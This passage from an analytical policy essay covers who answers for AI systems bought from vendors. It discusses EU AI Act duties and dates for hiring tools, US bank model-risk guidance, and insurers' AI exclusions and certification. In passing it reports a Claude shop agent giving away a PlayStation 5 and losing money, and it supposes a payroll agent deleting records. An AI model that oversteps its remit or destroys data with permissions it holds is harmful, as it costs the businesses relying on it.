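| Let recruiters interpret scores | How a score changes when part of a CV is missing | Which features the model used internally |
| Keep the system robust | Version records and alerts about unusual scores | What the developer changed in an update |

If the maker trains no model, its duty to control data quality covers only the data it uses for testing. It would have to show that its test CVs resemble those of real applicants, but not that the developer chose its training data well.

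Punzi and colleagues argue that access to the authorities' longer list would let makers assess and take the measures the Act requires. It would help them document the model's design and known biases, but nothing listed in either annex would explain why one applicant scored 62 and another 71. An open model doesn't fully solve this problem, since a firm can have all the parameters and still not understand how they produce an answer. The researchers haven't yet tested their questions on a working product and didn't report asking any developer for its documentation. Some developers might provide more than the law requires.

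An employer that buys a hiring tool relies on the tool's maker, which relies on the model's developer. The employer may have to explain to rejected applicants what part the AI played in the decision, and its main source is the maker's instructions. The tool may also have had no outside check, because the maker assesses its own compliance. According to the Official Journal's text, outside assessment bodies currently have a role in only one of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, biometric systems.

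The maker must state the tool's accuracy in its instructions, but this may be of little use to an employer if the tool is an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that many tasks for agents have no single correct result to measure against. Performance can also change from one workplace to another. Anthropic had a Claude agent run a small office shop, and its results improved substantially in a second trial at the company's own offices, but the same system gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal*.

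### When the duties apply

The most useful rights for downstream firms are not yet in force. The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, because the standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' documentation under Article 53 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
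| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Developers have until August 2027 to prepare documentation for models they released before August 2025.

Hiring tools already on the market by December 2027 will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The exemption also covers new copies of the same tool, so a maker could keep selling it to new customers without meeting the requirements. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. If it does, most exemptions will probably be short, because developers retire models often. Otherwise, a tool could stay exempt even after the part that scores applicants had changed completely. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

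### What US supervisors expect of banks

Long before chatbots existed, banks used models to estimate whether borrowers would repay or how much a portfolio might lose, and many bought these models from vendors that would not reveal the code. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, in which they told banks to require evidence from vendors about a model's design, test results and limitations. If the vendor withheld the code, the bank was to rely more on other checks, such as changing the inputs to see how the results responded and comparing the model with alternatives. The regulators also told banks to plan for losing a vendor.

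The guidance gave banks a reason to ask a vendor for information and to buy elsewhere if the vendor refused, though it gave them no legal right to that information. A vendor that wanted to sell to many banks probably found it worthwhile to prepare some answers.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the central principle that a bank remains responsible for its use of a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps the details secret. The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not get the underlying code, data or methodology, but still advise it to understand the model's design, have someone validate it, and monitor its performance. A bank can hire outsiders to do the validation, but it has to reach its own view, as it does under the OCC's definition of "investment grade".

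How much work this takes depends on the model's *materiality*, meaning how much of the business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. A model that decides which customers receive a leaflet may need only occasional monitoring, but the same model needs thorough testing if the bank starts using it to approve mortgages. Likewise, the payroll company could reasonably check an agent that writes test data much less than one that edits live payroll records.

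*Effective challenge* means critical analysis by people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them, and have the standing to get them fixed. All three conditions matter. S&P's committee was independent enough to reject one of ABN Amro's assumptions about the Rembrandt notes, but it missed the false volatility figure. In other firms, the analyst finds the fault but lacks the standing to stop the sales manager from launching the product.

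*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's results with what later happened. Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 2% of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default in a year. The bank expects 200 defaults and gets 260. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

so 260 is more than four standard deviations above the prediction. That is strong evidence of a fault in the model, unless something like a recession pushed many borrowers into default together. The bank can investigate by checking whether other models missed by as much. It needs no access to the vendor's code for any of this.

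The agencies also advise banks to consider risks that several models share. A bank might buy a fraud detector, a credit model and a collections tool from three vendors and later discover that all three products depend on the same flawed data. Firms that buy several AI products can have the same problem if the products all run on one developer's model.

### How the new guidance is weaker

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lets the frequency of model reviews vary, whereas SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. The part on vendors is also less detailed, and no longer tells banks to require test results from vendors or to plan for a vendor's disappearance. It does advise banks to document and justify any changes they make to customise a vendor's model.

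The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it uses many complex models, but otherwise decides for itself what is appropriate. This spares small banks paperwork that would do little for a simple model, but it gives the banks least able to question a vendor less help deciding what to ask.

Banks do not have to follow the new guidance, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. But they may have to wait until the problem is serious, even though a missing validation report could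 reveal the weakness before it causes a loss.

The most important omission for AI is in a footnote, where the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are left to choose suitable controls for them through their existing risk management. Other AI models, such as one trained only to detect fraud, remain covered.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, and an agent that answers customers' emails doesn't fit that description well. Nobody can review a large language model's billions of parameters the way validators can question the assumptions behind a credit model with 30 inputs. If examiners expected such a review, banks might avoid useful tools or produce long documents that established very little.

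Still, the exclusion means the guidance would stop applying if a bank replaced its credit model with a generative model that outputs the same kind of default probability, even though the replacement would be harder to understand and more likely to change without notice. The agencies could have kept the parts of the guidance that don't depend on understanding a model's internals, such as effective challenge, materiality and outcomes analysis. These would all make sense for an agent that handles disputed card payments. For example, the bank could compare the agent's decisions with the final outcome of each dispute and let someone outside the project restrict the agent's permissions.

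The agencies have promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, which will invite comments from banks, vendors and the public. It may lead to new guidance but creates no duties itself. Under the agencies' separate 2023 guidance on suppliers, hiring another company doesn't reduce a bank's own responsibility. Meanwhile, banks set their own AI policies. Many large ones already have teams that validate models, and these teams can apply the same methods to generative AI without instructions from a supervisor. In Europe, Intesa Sanpaolo's work on the 488 questions is an example of a bank preparing in this way before the high-risk rules apply to it.

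The EU's right to documents and the US duty to validate would work better together. Documents are of little use to a firm with nobody to read them, and a firm will struggle to validate a model if the vendor won't answer questions. Investors covered by the OCC's guidance on bonds and the EU's checks on securitisations at least had documents to analyse. A US bank that buys an AI agent may find that its own policy requires scrutiny but the vendor will explain only what the system card already covers.

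### What insurers ask for

Insurers can also make deployers check their AI, by charging more for risky systems or refusing to cover them. Some have started by refusing coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

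If the payroll company's agent deleted records, these exclusions would matter less than their names suggest, because standard US general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property and usually wouldn't have paid for the loss anyway. The company should check whether its cyber insurance and its cover for professional errors exclude AI. It should also check whether they pay when an agent destroys data using permissions the company gave it, since some cyber policies mainly cover attacks by outsiders.

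Other insurers insure AI agents that meet certain conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 for security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. Outside auditors check a company's controls, and the standard calls for technical tests at least every three months. AIUC arranges insurance for agents that pass.

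AIUC's insurance partners have a reason to want strict tests because they must pay for failures, but AIUC also wants companies to adopt its standard, which is a reason to make the tests easier to pass. The balance between these incentives depends partly on how much of each loss AIUC and its partners would bear. If a policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer has much less reason than the customer to worry about a failure that would cost the customer $20 million.

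Suppose a certificate costs a software company $50,000 a year and reduces its insurance premium by $80,000. The company gains $30,000 a year even if it learns nothing from the audit, so the certificate works like a bank's AAA rating. Large customers could add to the pressure to get certified by refusing to buy from vendors without a certificate. Many already require SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines a software company's security controls. Some customers read these reports closely, and others only check that the vendor has one.

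It is too early to conclude that buyers or insurers use AIUC-1 mechanically. The payroll company would be doing so if it gave an agent write access only because the vendor had a certificate, without checking which version, tools and permissions the auditor had examined. Tests every three months could also miss a short-lived version, such as the July version of Sol in ChatGPT.
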